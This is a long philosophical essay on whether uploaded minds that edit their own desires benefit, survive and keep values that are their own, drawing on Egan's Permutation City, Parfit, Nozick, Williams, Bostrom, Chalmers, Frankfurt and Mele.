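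The cases that favour the proactive view mostly involve adding something. The friend who discovers a new dish still likes the old ones, and Mark had almost no pleasures to lose. The athlete, by contrast, would have to give up what he has lived for. The case that an edit benefits someone is therefore much stronger when it fills a gap than when it replaces a passion she already has. Peer replaces his occupation every few decades, but he has never been attached enough to one to mind losing it.

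### The man who counted grass

None of these repairs depends on what the desire is for. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that counting grass is good for this man. In Parfit's version, which is harder to accept, the man knows that he could achieve important and useful results in applied mathematics but still prefers to count grass.

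Peer has made nearly the same choice. He studied the human brain for sixty-seven years, then wrote more than three hundred comic operas, with librettos in three languages. Next he read every higher mathematics text in the central library and added several important results to group theory. His software then moved him on to making table legs. He regrets nothing, so a desire theorist has no grounds for calling the move a loss.

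A defender of the desire theory might reply that nobody who understood the alternatives would choose a life of counting grass. Parfit thought this reply inadequate, because a theory that is wrong about an imagined case is still wrong. Self-editing would weaken the reply further, because anyone with access to the right settings could quickly come to want that life sincerely, even while fully informed about the alternatives.

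Parfit ends with a theory that combines the others. Knowledge, love, rational activity and the awareness of beauty may have little value for someone who takes no pleasure in them, and pleasure in worthless things may also have little value. Doing worthwhile things while strongly wanting to be doing them would then be what is good for people.

This theory gives the most believable account of which edits help. Ruth has a worthwhile activity within reach but lacks the desire for it, which an edit could supply. The grass-counter has plenty of desire and would benefit from an edit that redirected it to mathematics. The woman with the red tree gains nothing from her new desire, because it isn't a desire for anything worthwhile. Peer's case falls in between, since making furniture well is a real craft, though probably less valuable than his mathematics.

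The theory needs a list of worthwhile things, and Parfit doesn't defend one. A critic could fairly ask what justifies including operas but not lawns.

### Nozick's machines

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) used a series of imaginary machines to find out what people want besides pleasure. In the famous one, the experience machine, a person floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She has whatever experiences she chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel, and doesn't know that she is in the tank. Nozick expects most people to refuse, because they want to do things and not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and he argues that someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave, kind or witty.

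Nozick then imagines a transformation machine, which turns people into whatever sort of person they want to be, as long as they remain themselves. This answers the objection about character. Nozick still thinks that nobody would use it to become brave and witty and then climb into the tank, so people care about something besides their experiences and what they are like. A third machine produces any result in the world that its user would have produced, and Nozick finds that unsatisfying too. He suggests that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them.

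Someone who can edit her own motives has part of what Nozick calls a transformation machine, and in a footnote he considers whether using one is cheating. If she uses it once, she still faces obstacles, and her new starting point is no less deserved than the one her genes and upbringing gave her. If she could use it as often as she liked, she could meet every difficulty by becoming someone who finds it easy. Nozick asks whether anything would then be left for her to do.

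The footnote suggests a point in Peer's favour, which is that his software changes what he wants to do, but he still has to do it himself. When he became fascinated by the brain, he spent sixty-seven years working out the answers instead of having them written into his memory.

Peer has better contact with reality than the person in the tank. He knows that his workshop is software, and his theorems are as true there as anywhere. The table legs are a weaker case, because 162,329 of them are stored in a warehouse and none is used in a table.

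### The 162,329th leg

Yudkowsky finds that warehouse the most horrifying thing in *Permutation City*. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), he concedes that carving one table leg might be worthwhile if it taught the carver something. But Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he didn't learn from earlier ones, and a mind that changes so little is "scarcely experiencing time". Yudkowsky adds that if Peer is willing to alter himself to find this fascinating, he might as well take up noughts and crosses.

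Suppose Peer learns the same amount each time he doubles the number of legs he has made, which is a common pattern for manual skills. He then learned as much from his second leg as from his third and fourth together. He has been through about seventeen doublings, and the remaining 37,671 legs on the way to 200,000 are less than a third of another, so they would teach him less than a third of what he learned from the second leg.

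Yudkowsky thinks the best problems lie between the trivial and the impossible. Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube can solve one and discover deep ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the others in place. The next cube is less exciting because she already has those ideas. Learning therefore uses up fun, but it also creates more by making once-impossible problems merely very hard.

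Yudkowsky thinks that a mind that lived long enough would probably not run out of new ideas. His example is the Busy Beaver problem, the problem of finding the longest time that a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. For one to four states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps. For five, mathematicians proved in 2024 that the answer is 47,176,870. No single method can find the answer for every number of states, which suggests that the supply of new ideas is endless. Yudkowsky calls this argument inconclusive and admits that an eternity spent on slightly larger machines may not sound very exciting.

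A commenter on the essay objects that Yudkowsky has misread the novel. Peer took up table legs because his exoself picks his occupations at random, and a dull one happened to follow several demanding ones, not because he had run out of anything better. This seems right, and it means Egan isn't suggesting that only carpentry is left after group theory and opera, but it doesn't make the carpentry more instructive.

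Another commenter defends the carpentry itself, arguing that a craftsman can pursue perfection without ever reaching it, because he can always find some flaw in the grain, and even a perfect leg wouldn't prove that the next one will be perfect. Someone else mentions a mathematics professor who has made a great many bows and still enjoys it. These replies work well for a craftsman who is trying to improve. Whether they work for Peer depends on what he wants, and Egan has him looking forward to reaching 200,000 legs. Peer would have a better answer to Yudkowsky if he hoped to make one flawless leg.

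A third objection is harder to answer. One commenter can't see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem is better than turning another table leg. If nobody needs either, the difference must be that only the mathematics enlarges the mind, which may not persuade someone who doesn't already value an enlarged mind. A later commenter, who likes the idea of whittling in utopia, is disturbed that Peer altered himself to want it, not by the repetition.

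### Boredom, or somebody else's life

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay on the tedium of immortality that an endless life would be bad for anyone with a human character. His example is Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Czech play and opera, who has been forty-two for three hundred years thanks to an elixir. She is bored, cold and indifferent because everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she eventually refuses the elixir and dies.

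Elina could have avoided boredom only by changing her character. Williams thinks that some desires, such as the desire to finish a book or raise a child, give people a reason to go on living. He also thinks a future life is worth hoping for only if it is still that person's life and is suitably connected to the aims they have now. If Elina changed enough to stay interested, her later life might have nothing to do with what she had wanted to live for.

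Peer avoids boredom completely. After seven thousand years he is absorbed in his work, and if he ever began to tire of it, his software could give him something else. In exchange, he accepts the other danger, because nothing he cares about while writing operas gives him a reason to look forward to making table legs. Egan knew of this danger. Farnell (2000), in *Attempting Immortality*, quotes a passage from late in the novel in which a woman wonders about a man who may have rebuilt himself and asks where the line falls between self-transformation and death.

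We can apply Williams's condition about aims without settling whether Peer remains the same person. Peer meets it only weakly, in that he still cares about his partner and wants there to be a next passion, whatever it is. Most people hope for much more. A composer who wants to live long enough to finish her opera gets little comfort from hearing that she will one day be passionate about lathes.

Williams's dilemma is less threatening to someone who changes slowly and for reasons. People of seventy seldom want what they wanted at twenty, yet most still think of themselves as the same person. Their new interests usually grow out of earlier ones, as when a pianist takes up composing and then the history of instruments. An upload could keep such a process going by making small edits to its values. Peer gives up that continuity by changing his interests at random, though the technology doesn't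 require him to.

Williams also considered simply removing boredom, and thought it no solution. A lack of boredom, like boredom itself, can be a sign that a person isn't paying enough attention. If Peer would find table legs boring once he thought about them clearly, then his contentment depends on his not doing so.

### Minds that can feel however they like

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) takes up this problem for a whole society. He imagines a world in which no practical purpose requires human effort and human nature is fully malleable. According to The Independent, he calls the most extreme form of this world a "plastic utopia", in which people can configure anything they like, including their bodies and states of mind.

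Bostrom uses Peer to distinguish feeling bored from having a boring life. People with full control over their own minds could remove the feeling of boredom, but their lives could still be boring. He considers this a drawback of the edit. In a sentence quoted in the Kirkus review of *Deep Utopia*, he warns that removing the feeling would take people further from "the normative ideal that our attitudes should match reality".

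The online essay *Utopic Nightmares* argues the opposite. Boredom was useful because it drove people to explore and invent. Once further inventions no longer improve anybody's life enough to justify the boredom, people might reasonably edit it out, or at least control when they feel it. The essay notes that people already manage their feelings by avoiding company that makes them miserable. But avoiding company only changes a person's situation. Someone who edits himself to enjoy a dreary party also loses the ability to notice that it is dreary.

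According to Scott Alexander's review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom suggests ways to live in utopia for people with increasingly strict views of what counts as cheating. The least strict could choose permanent artificial bliss. Those who object to that could spend their time appreciating great art with improved minds. If they began to run out of art, they could change what they find interesting and notice finer distinctions. Those who want a risk of failure could climb Everest on foot, as climbers do now even though helicopters exist. Those who want to make a difference to somebody could climb it for a person who has arranged to be sad unless they succeed. Alexander finds this last suggestion gimmicky, which seems fair. Bostrom also suggests honouring a dead grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her, which no machine could do for them.

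Bostrom also defends repetition. Drinking tea gives no deep insight, he says, but the "162,330th cup" may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. The number is one more than Peer's total of table legs, presumably on purpose. Bostrom's point is true of tea, which takes ten minutes and leaves the rest of the day free. A life can contain a lot of repetition without harm if there is enough else in it, but at ten legs a day, Peer's total represents more than forty-four years of work.

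Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, describes Bostrom's reply to the stronger complaint that such lives would be meaningless. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value, which people whose efforts are redundant can't do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that isn't enough. Hammerton thinks this reply is plausible but unfinished. Bostrom also suggests that intense beauty and pleasure might compensate for a shortage of meaning, but he doesn't provide a way to weigh one against the other. Judging Peer's life would require such a weighing, since he has all the satisfaction anyone could want and little else.

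The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone would face this problem for long. Schwitzgebel's *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) begins by pointing out that no technology can give everybody first place in a contest or control over other people, but its main argument is about reproduction. Evolution needs only inherited traits that affect how fast their bearers multiply. Once a single line of minds copies itself faster than its members die, it grows exponentially. At 1 per cent a year, it would be about a thousand trillion times larger after 3,500 years. The space its members could reach grows far more slowly, because even at nearly the speed of light, doubling the travel time gives only eight times the volume.

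The descendants would therefore compete for energy and room, and everyone else would have to compete with them, even those with no interest in reproducing. They would all have difficult and important things to do, though Schwitzgebel doesn't assume that they would fight, since evolution often rewards cooperation. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Robin Hanson similarly doubts that creatures like present-day people would stay rich, peaceful and in charge for long.

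Schwitzgebel offers this as a guess about what would be stable, and a government that strictly controlled copying might prove it wrong. The guess also doesn't settle whether Peer is wasting his life, because a contented woodworker could be doing that whether or not his world lasts. If the guess is right, though, Peer would have less time, because his workshop and warehouse take up computing power that some ambitious neighbour would eventually want for something else.

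## Whether the person survives the change

If each new passion replaces Peer with a different person, he has much less time than he thinks, however long the computer keeps running. Whether it does depends on what makes someone at one time the same individual as someone at another time, and not merely a very similar one. Philosophers call this the problem of personal identity.

### The reverse of uploading

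Peer began as a copy of a man called David Hawthorne. Whether or not Hawthorne survived the copying, Peer now exists and can alter his own mind. This section is about whether Peer survives altering it.

Editing an uploaded mind carries almost the opposite risk from uploading it. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) separates token identity, which belongs to one object, from type identity, which any exact copy shares. Shakespeare's handwritten manuscript of a play is a token, while the play itself is a type that a faithful copy preserves. Walker argues that uploading loses the token but preserves the type, and that this may be worth the loss. When an upload edits itself, the same program keeps running on the same machine, but the edits may remove the memories, tastes and aims that made up the type.

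Walker also imagines a man who will have a stroke tonight that will permanently damage his memory and intelligence. Aliens offer to make a healthy replica of him, but only one of the two bodies can survive. Most people Walker asked would rather the replica survived, because it would keep more of what matters about the man. If they are right, Peer shouldn't take much comfort from staying on the same computer during an edit that removes most of what he cares about.

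### Durham cheers up

In *Permutation City*, Durham and Maria are left behind in a collapsing universe. They can still escape, but Durham intends to kill himself. Maria begs him to come with her. His face freezes for a moment, then he beams and agrees, explaining that he has made a few adjustments to his mental state. Maria is relieved, until it occurs to her that Durham may have died and left her with a new companion who has his memories.

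*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a physical criterion of identity, by which a person survives as long as enough of their brain does and nobody else has enough of it. An upload has no brain, but a similar rule could require the same hardware to keep running. Durham would then survive his change of mood and any other edit, even one that gave him Maria's character and memories. But he would die soon afterwards, because he and Maria can escape only by copying themselves into a new universe. This is hard to accept, because the copying need not change anything about Durham that Maria would miss, whereas the edit might have changed almost everything.

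A memory theory implies, more sensibly, that Durham survives the escape, since he remembers Maria's invitation when he accepts it and will presumably remember it in the new universe. But Maria isn't worried about his memory. Parfit would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character, and anyone who agrees must think memory is only part of what a person can lose.

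Psychological theories therefore count other links as well. Parfit (1973) calls a link direct when it joins a memory to the experience remembered, an intention to the later act, or two expressions of the same lasting character trait. Connectedness means that such links hold between two times, while continuity requires only a chain of them. A woman who can't remember a certain day in March has no direct memory link to it, but she has continuity of memory with it if, on every day since, she remembered the day before.

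The links also need a suitable cause. Parfit imagines a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. His companion shouted something just before he fell, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people never remember the last moments before such a blow, so his apparent memory comes from being told.

Durham's edit is hard to classify under a theory that accepts only normal causes. Parfit counts a change of character as normal if the person deliberately brings it about, and as abnormal if it is radical, unwanted and due to something like direct tampering with the brain. Durham wanted the change but brought it about by tampering. Parfit prefers a wider theory that accepts any reliable cause, or any cause at all. He argues by analogy that if a camera wired to the optic nerve gave a blind man accurate visual experiences,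 it would hardly matter whether anyone called it seeing. On the wider theory, Durham's survival depends only on how many links remain, not on the method he used.

Egan doesn't reveal how much of Durham's character survives, though Durham promises to tell Maria what he did. If he removed only his despair, he resembles a patient whose depression lifts on a new drug, and people don't think such a patient has died. If he replaced his whole character, he may have kept little besides his memories.

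Suppose he gives her a complete list of the changes, and she still wants to know whether he is really Durham. Parfit thinks there may be nothing left to find out. He compares this to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with some of the old members, the same name and the same rules. If the rules don't cover the case, "the same club" and "a new club exactly like it" describe the same events, and Parfit calls the question of which is correct empty. Most people accept this easily about clubs but find it very hard to believe about themselves. Parfit (1982) observes that they expect the answer to be all or nothing, even though the links between the earlier and later person can hold to any degree.

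### Ten edits

Peer changes himself repeatedly, which separates connectedness from continuity much more sharply. Parfit calls connectedness strong when there are at least half as many direct links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. Continuity, in his stricter sense, is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. On the theory he favours, a later person is you if he alone is continuous with you in this way.

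Suppose each of Peer's edits keeps a random 80 per cent of the direct links that existed just before it, while his new life supplies fresh links to replace the lost ones. After n edits, 0.8ⁿ of the original links remain. The last column shows what happens if he protects 30 per cent of the original links from every edit and the rest decay as before.

| Edits | Original links remaining | Remaining if 30% are protected |
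|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 86% |
| 2 | 64% | 75% |
| 3 | 51% | 66% |
| 4 | 41% | 59% |
| 5 | 33% | 53% |
| 6 | 26% | 48% |
| 10 | 11% | 38% |

Without protection, Peer stops being strongly connected to his original self at the fourth edit. But each Peer shares 80 per cent of his links with the one before, so the chain of strong connections never breaks, and by Parfit's criterion the tenth Peer is the same person as the first. So is the hundredth, who would have about one in five billion of the original links, in practice none.

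The same thing happens, more slowly, to people who never edit themselves. Someone who kept 95 per cent of her links each year would have fewer than half of the original ones after fourteen years. A woman of sixty has few direct links with the girl she was at six, but hardly anyone concludes that the girl has died. Peer's situation is unusual because he may lose his links faster and could live long enough to lose them all.

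Peer could hold the total up indefinitely if he added enough invariants besides his interest in Kate. But to stay strongly connected to his present self for ever, he would have to protect half of his links, which would leave much of his mind unable to change. The percentages also treat all links as equal, so a memory of Tuesday's breakfast counts for as much as a lifelong love of music. Someone could keep 80 per cent of her links and still lose everything that her friends would recognise.

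The philosopher David Lewis takes connectedness more seriously than Parfit does. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) explains that Lewis requires direct connections for identity, so a human body that outlived those connections would later belong to a different person. *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (Lewis, 1983) describes a person as a collection of brief stages that are all suitably related to one another, and as large as such a collection can be.

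If the cutoff is set at half, the original unprotected Peer and his next three versions are connected closely enough to form one person. The first to fourth edited versions form another, the second to fifth form a third, and so on. The strange result is that any version in the middle of the series belongs to four people at once. If the cutoff is lowered to 40 per cent, the same version belongs to five. Lewis admits that the choice of cutoff is more or less arbitrary, and it is hard to believe that changing it could add a person to the workshop.

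Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, argues that a related problem, raised by the philosopher Mark Johnston, still stands. It concerns personites, which are person-like things that share part of a person's life and end sooner. If Peer's woodworking decades make up a personite, and it matters morally as a person does, then Peer wrongs it whenever he makes it work for a reward that only a later phase will enjoy. But everybody does this. A student who spends a miserable winter learning Finnish for a summer in Helsinki, for example, would be exploiting a personite that ceases to exist in the spring. Most people would sooner reject the idea of personites than stop working for later rewards.

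### What Peer and Kate each need to assume

Peer eventually tells Kate that he has been an endless series of people, happy for their own private reasons and joined by "the faintest thread of memory". He sees no need for them to take turns, so he proposes to become thousands of people at once, who will keep her company.

Kate objects that Peer is one person because he remembers himself and believes he is one. She says that if he carries out the plan, he will die, and the people his software creates won't be him in any way. Peer answers that being happy for strange reasons is all that defines him now, so when those people are happy, they will be him.

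Peer's view of his past depends on two premises: that the links between his phases are weak, and that a single person must have strong links between every two phases of his life. The first is believable for phases thousands of years apart. Lewis would have some sympathy with the second, but Parfit would not, because he thinks an unbroken chain is enough. To show that the chain broke, Peer would need to find at least one edit that kept fewer than half of the links. He may have made one on the night he switched from group theory to making table legs. Egan doesn't say how many links each edit kept, but Peer feels as distant from the carpenter as from the opera composer, who came earlier. That would be odd if his links had faded steadily. However, his feeling may reflect how little the occupations have in common rather than how few links remain.

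Peer's view of the future is much weaker. If being happy for strange reasons is enough to be Peer, then a stranger who is happy collecting bus tickets is Peer too. The claim also fits badly with what he has just told Kate, because if no single Peer lasted through the series, there is no one Peer whom the new people could be.

Kate's defence of Peer's past assumes that his memories and his belief about who he is settle whether he is the same person. Belief can't settle this, because a second copy of Peer would be equally sure of being the original. Memory is a better criterion, provided it has the right cause, but Peer's complaint is that he remembers so little.

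Her conclusion about the plan is better supported, since either of two arguments leads to it. Peer supplies the first himself. Each of his past selves came with a sense of being the same old "me", but he now calls this a distraction and sees no reason to put it into the new people. The fewer links to him they inherit, the weaker their claim to be him. The second argument would hold even if every one of them inherited his whole mind. Any two of the new people are different individuals, so they can't both be Peer, and neither has a better claim than the other.

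Parfit accepts the second argument, which is why his criterion rules out branching. But he denies that branching is as bad as death, asking, in a line that Weir quotes, "how can a double success be a failure?" If one successor with Peer's memories and his love for Kate would be as good as ordinary survival, then adding a second such successor can't make the outcome as bad as death. On Parfit's view, connectedness and continuity are what matter, and these can hold between one person and several.

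So he could agree with Peer that nothing deep holds the phases together, and that Peer has little reason to care specially about a future phase with hardly any links to him. He could also agree with Kate that the thousands wouldn't be Peer, though her "in any way" would be too strong if they inherited some of his memories or his interest in her. If they inherited nothing of his, Peer would be dying and leaving some happy people behind, which might be generous, but Kate would be right to grieve.

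### Does it help to go slowly?

Many people would feel safer changing over thousands of years, as Peer does, than in a moment, as Durham does. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that growth preserves the self if it is smooth enough.

The best-known support for this idea comes from gradual uploading. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month. It seems absurd that Dave should die in any particular month, and if he survives each one, the person who remains after 100 months is Dave. A critic could reply that Dave survives to a smaller and smaller degree. Chalmers sees no reason to believe this, since the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, and the same reasoning would imply that ordinary life gradually kills us.

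Chalmers then shortens the process from years to hours and then to minutes, and finds no point at which the answer should change. If Dave stays awake throughout, his stream of consciousness never breaks, which Chalmers regards as an extremely strong reason to think that Dave survives. Chalmers also argues, more briefly, that a person can survive changes in how their mind works. He considers it reasonable to hold that someone survives an overhaul of their cognitive system if it happens one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

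The extension is less secure than the original argument. During gradual uploading, every new part does the same job as the part it replaces, so after 100 months Dave still loves his wife and hates olives. A mind that edits its values ends up with different ones. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, objects even to the original argument, because the first step can be harmless without the last one being so. Weir thinks he could survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Chalmers can answer that circuits do the work of neurons and Lego doesn't. That answer doesn't work for an edit to values, which is meant to make part of the mind work differently.

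If smooth change were enough for survival, too many cases would also count as survival. Peer could replace 1 per cent of his memories and character with Kate's every month, until after 100 months there were two Kates and nobody who remembered making table legs. By this standard, Peer would have survived as a second Kate. A defender could reply that this isn't growth, because nothing in Peer's aims or experience leads towards it. That seems right, but it means survival depends largely on the direction of the change and the reasons for it, which a slow pace doesn't provide.

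In the 80 per cent example, four edits that each keep 80 per cent of the links leave 41 per cent of them, and a single large edit could leave the same 41 per cent. According to the chain theory, the upload survives the four small edits because each neighbouring pair is strongly connected, but doesn't survive the large one because it leaves fewer than half the links in one step. Yet the final mind could be identical in both cases. The only difference would be that the first upload paused three times along the way, perhaps for a second each time, and it is very hard to see how those pauses could determine whether he survives.

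An upload who lives for a year between edits can discover that the last one was a mistake and refuse the next. She may also keep more links in total, because she can see what she is losing. These are good reasons to change slowly, but a sudden edit that preserved the same links would be no worse for her survival.

### A reason to want it

Someone who hopes to live for thousands of years and change beyond recognition needs it to be true that she can survive the changes and that surviving them is worth wanting. Weir argues that the usual reasons for believing she can survive undermine the belief that survival is worth wanting. He directs this argument at transhumanists, who want to use technology to escape the limits of human life, but it applies equally to an existing upload considering a long series of edits.

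Weir contrasts two views of identity. On the intuitive view, being the same person is a further fact beyond physical or psychological continuity, and it probably requires something like an indivisible soul. On the reductive view, which Parfit holds, identity consists only of those continuities. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 17 per cent a biological view and 12 per cent a further-fact view. Many of the rest were undecided or thought there was no fact of the matter.

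If the intuitive view is true, survival matters as much as people ordinarily think, and a person could in principle survive any change. Peer might keep the same soul when he took up opera, or even if he turned into Kate. But no scan could show whether he had kept it, and a new soul with all of Peer's memories might already have replaced the old one when he made his first table leg. Weir concludes that the only way to be fairly confident of surviving is to change as little as possible.

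If the reductive view is true, an upload can check whether she would survive a change, since the links can be examined in her software. But Weir agrees with Parfit that identity then loses its importance, because whether a future person counts as you depends partly on an arbitrary decision about how many links to require, and nothing that important could depend on such a decision. She can still care about the links themselves, but this concern is more modest and shrinks as they weaken. On this view too, an upload who cares about her future has reason to avoid drastic edits.

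One reply, from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, is that people who learn that survival is just a kind of continuity should start to value that continuity, rather than stop valuing survival. Similarly, a man who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces should start to care about solids with six square faces.

Weir replies with an example about a different stone. If someone treasures an amethyst because he believes it prevents drunkenness, and then discovers that it is ordinary violet quartz, he would be right to think less of it.

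Which comparison fits depends on what people valued about survival. Someone who valued it because her soul would go on has lost her reason for valuing it, like the owner of the amethyst. But a father who wants to be alive next year to see his daughter finish school mostly hopes for things that links can provide. He wants someone to be there who loves her, remembers teaching her to read and has kept his promise to come. If he learned that he had no soul, he would probably still want to go. Weir would rather live on through children and philosophy articles than through a copy that isn't him in any deeper sense. That preference is reasonable, but others needn't share it.

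The argument also applies to ordinary people. If the reductive view removes most of the reason to want to survive a thousand edits, it also removes much of the reason to want to survive another week. Parfit accepted something close to this and found it consoling. People who can't accept it have grounds to doubt that the reductive view makes survival unimportant, and Weir's dilemma depends on that inference.

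Even so, a father who is content with links needs some of them to remain, and the further he edits himself from the man who made the promise, the less the person at the school gates will be what he hoped for. But how much he should mind may not depend only on how many links break. Ruth would break some by giving up old habits to become a person who practises every evening, but she has wanted to be that person for years, so the change would also carry out one of her intentions.

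## Whether the new values are the agent's own

If Ruth's edit works, her friends may tell her that she has become a different woman. They will mean that her character has changed, not that the old Ruth is dead, and they will still expect her to repay the money she borrowed in March. An upload could survive an edit and still lose much of the character that made her who she was.

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), the philosopher Marya Schechtman separates the question of whether a person survives from the question of which desires, values and actions are truly that person's own. Someone with amnesia who asks "Who am I?" wants to know her name and where she lives. A teenager who asks it in the middle of a crisis already knows those facts and wants to know which desires and values are truly hers.

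DeGrazia, in *Human Identity and Bioethics*, similarly distinguishes numerical identity, the continued existence of one individual, from narrative identity, the traits that matter most to how a person sees herself. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that DeGrazia takes people to be essentially human animals, who exist for as long as the organism does. On that view, an upload is not the person whose brain was scanned. But she would still have a conception of herself, and so a narrative identity to keep or lose.

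Schechtman thinks a trait belongs to a person if it has a place in the story by which she makes sense of her life. She must be able to tell that part of the story when asked, and it must fit the facts. Ruth can easily explain her edit, because it helped her do something she already thought worthwhile. In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) considers the complaint that technologies for improving human traits threaten identity, and defends changes that a person makes autonomously and identifies with. Ruth's edit seems to be such a change.

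Peer's only explanation for making table legs is that his software picked them. In the niin & näin interview *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, Schechtman discusses a later comparison of identity to a piece of music, whose structure unfolds over time. By that comparison, Peer's life seems to lack a continuous structure, because his interests keep being replaced. He might answer that he likes these changes, and that liking them is the most lasting thing about him.

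### Approving of a desire

A desire can fit clearly into a person's life story and still be unwelcome, as it is for the many smokers who know exactly how they started and wish they hadn't. Frankfurt therefore held that a desire is a person's own when she identifies with it. His unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to be rid of the craving, so when he takes the drug, the craving moves him almost as an outside force would. A willing addict, who is delighted with his craving, acts on a desire of his own.

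The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just another desire. If it needs the backing of a third to count as the person's own, the third will need a fourth, and so on. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when the endorsement is wholehearted, meaning that the person isn't divided about the desire and, having thought about it, has no wish to change her attitude. By this standard, the desire to gamble was alien to the Parkinson's patients whose gambling horrified them, while Mr. B.'s love of Johnny Cash was apparently his own.

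An editor could meet the standard by installing the endorsement along with the desire. Suppose a stranger breaks into Ruth's files and gives her a passion for collecting beer mats. He also removes any reservations she would have had, so that she approves of it completely when she reflects on it. The loyalty implant does much the same to Nick in *Quarantine*. Frankfurt accepted that such a desire would be the person's own, however they came to identify with it.

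This view has some merit. A woman who loves sailing because her parents kept a boat didn't choose her parents, and nobody tells her the love is really theirs. But Ruth's approval of the beer mats seems to count for very little, because the stranger wrote that approval too.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele developed this objection in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard, has thought carefully about her priorities and is content with them. Beth is equally talented but has wider interests and publishes less. Their dean wants more articles, so he has psychologists secretly erase Beth's priorities and give her Ann's. Beth notices the change, examines her new values and wholeheartedly endorses them, but she now judges them by Ann's values.

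Nobody could find the difference between Ann and Beth by inspecting their present minds. Yet Ann seems to govern her own life in a way that Beth doesn't. If so, whether a value is someone's own depends partly on how she got it.

Mele sets out conditions that are together enough to show that a person is compelled to have a value:

- She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.
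- She is practically unable to get rid of it.
- She did not arrange the bypassing.
- She neither has nor had any attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, apart from ones that came from the same sort of interference.

An upload who edits herself may bypass her own reasoning as completely as the dean's psychologists bypassed Beth's. But she arranged the edit, so Mele's conditions don't show that she is compelled. Ruth can also point out that she already thought playing the piano was worthwhile. The man who had no interest in music before his edit has to rely mainly on having arranged it.

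That answers the complaint that somebody else has taken over, but it doesn't guarantee that the person chose the value she ended up with. Carver didn't foresee what his implant would do to his love for his wife. Peer chose table legs only in the sense that he chose to let chance pick an interest for him. Nobody else imposed that interest on him, but it doesn't reflect his earlier tastes.

A request for an edit can also result from interference. Suppose an employer secretly makes a clerk care about efficiency above all else, and she then asks for a dozen edits to remove her other interests. She arranged the edits herself, but only because of what her employer did. Mele doesn't accept attitudes that came from interference as evidence that a new value is the agent's own, and it would be sensible to treat the clerk's requests with the same suspicion.

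A defender of Frankfurt can ask how a theory about an agent's history applies to a mind with almost no history. Yatima, in *Diaspora*, began with traits that the conceptory had set at random. By Mele's account this was harmless, because nobody yet existed whose judgement the conceptory could bypass. Ann's parents also shaped her before she could object, but she later had years to question what they had taught her. When Beth was given Ann's values, she lost the values she would have used to question them.

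### Sour grapes

Circumstances can also change people's desires without their agreement. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting what he can't get, through a process he neither chose nor noticed. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which somebody deliberately shapes her desires according to what she wants to want. She is more likely to learn to think better of what she can have than to think less of what she can't, as the fox does. Ruth would be learning to think better of something she can have, since the piano is already in her living room.

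An upload could deliberately stop wanting what she can't have, as the fox did without noticing. Suppose the company that runs her computer stops her from calling her brother, and she edits away the wish to call him. Her indifference is her own to the extent that she arranged it and knew why. But the company is responsible for the choice she faced, and it benefits from the edit because she no longer complains. One helpful test is whether she would still want the edit if she were free to call, as Ruth would still want hers whatever other options she had.

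The question is less damning if nobody could remove the obstacle. If the brother had died, an edit that eased her longing to talk to him would be more like consolation than surrender. But it might still dull her memory of what he meant to her. Nick's artificial comfort disgusted him once he had finally grieved.

### Learning to love music

People usually come to love classical music slowly. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), explains why this gradual process matters. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects the music contains something she can't yet hear. She can't fully explain why it deserves her time, because doing so would require the appreciation she lacks. Meanwhile, she may promise herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony.

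Callard calls the student's reason proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a value she doesn't yet grasp. The chocolate appeals to her now, but she wants something she expects to understand better later. A classmate who only wants an easy grade already knows what he wants from the class, while the student thinks her present taste is deficient and hopes the class will correct it.

Suppose the man with no interest in music edits himself overnight and now longs to play. He has never struggled with a piece, changed his mind about a composer or thought of giving up. Each class gave the student some evidence about whether music was worth loving, and she could have left if she had found nothing in it, but the man skipped all of those classes. He may also be unable to say what is good about a sonata, while she can point to the bar where the key changes and explain what it does.

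A value doesn't have to form slowly to be a person's own. Mr. B. took to Johnny Cash after hearing one song, and many parents love a child within a day of meeting it. Nobody thinks these loves belong to somebody else because they came quickly. A gradual process can also be worse than a sudden one, as when a sect spends two years wearing down a recruit.

After the edit, the man can also do what the student did before acquiring the new value. He can take the class, find out what he likes and drop the piano if it disappoints him, provided the edit leaves him able to. A better edit might only make him curious and patient enough to attend the class, which many students fail to do. That would leave Callard's process intact.

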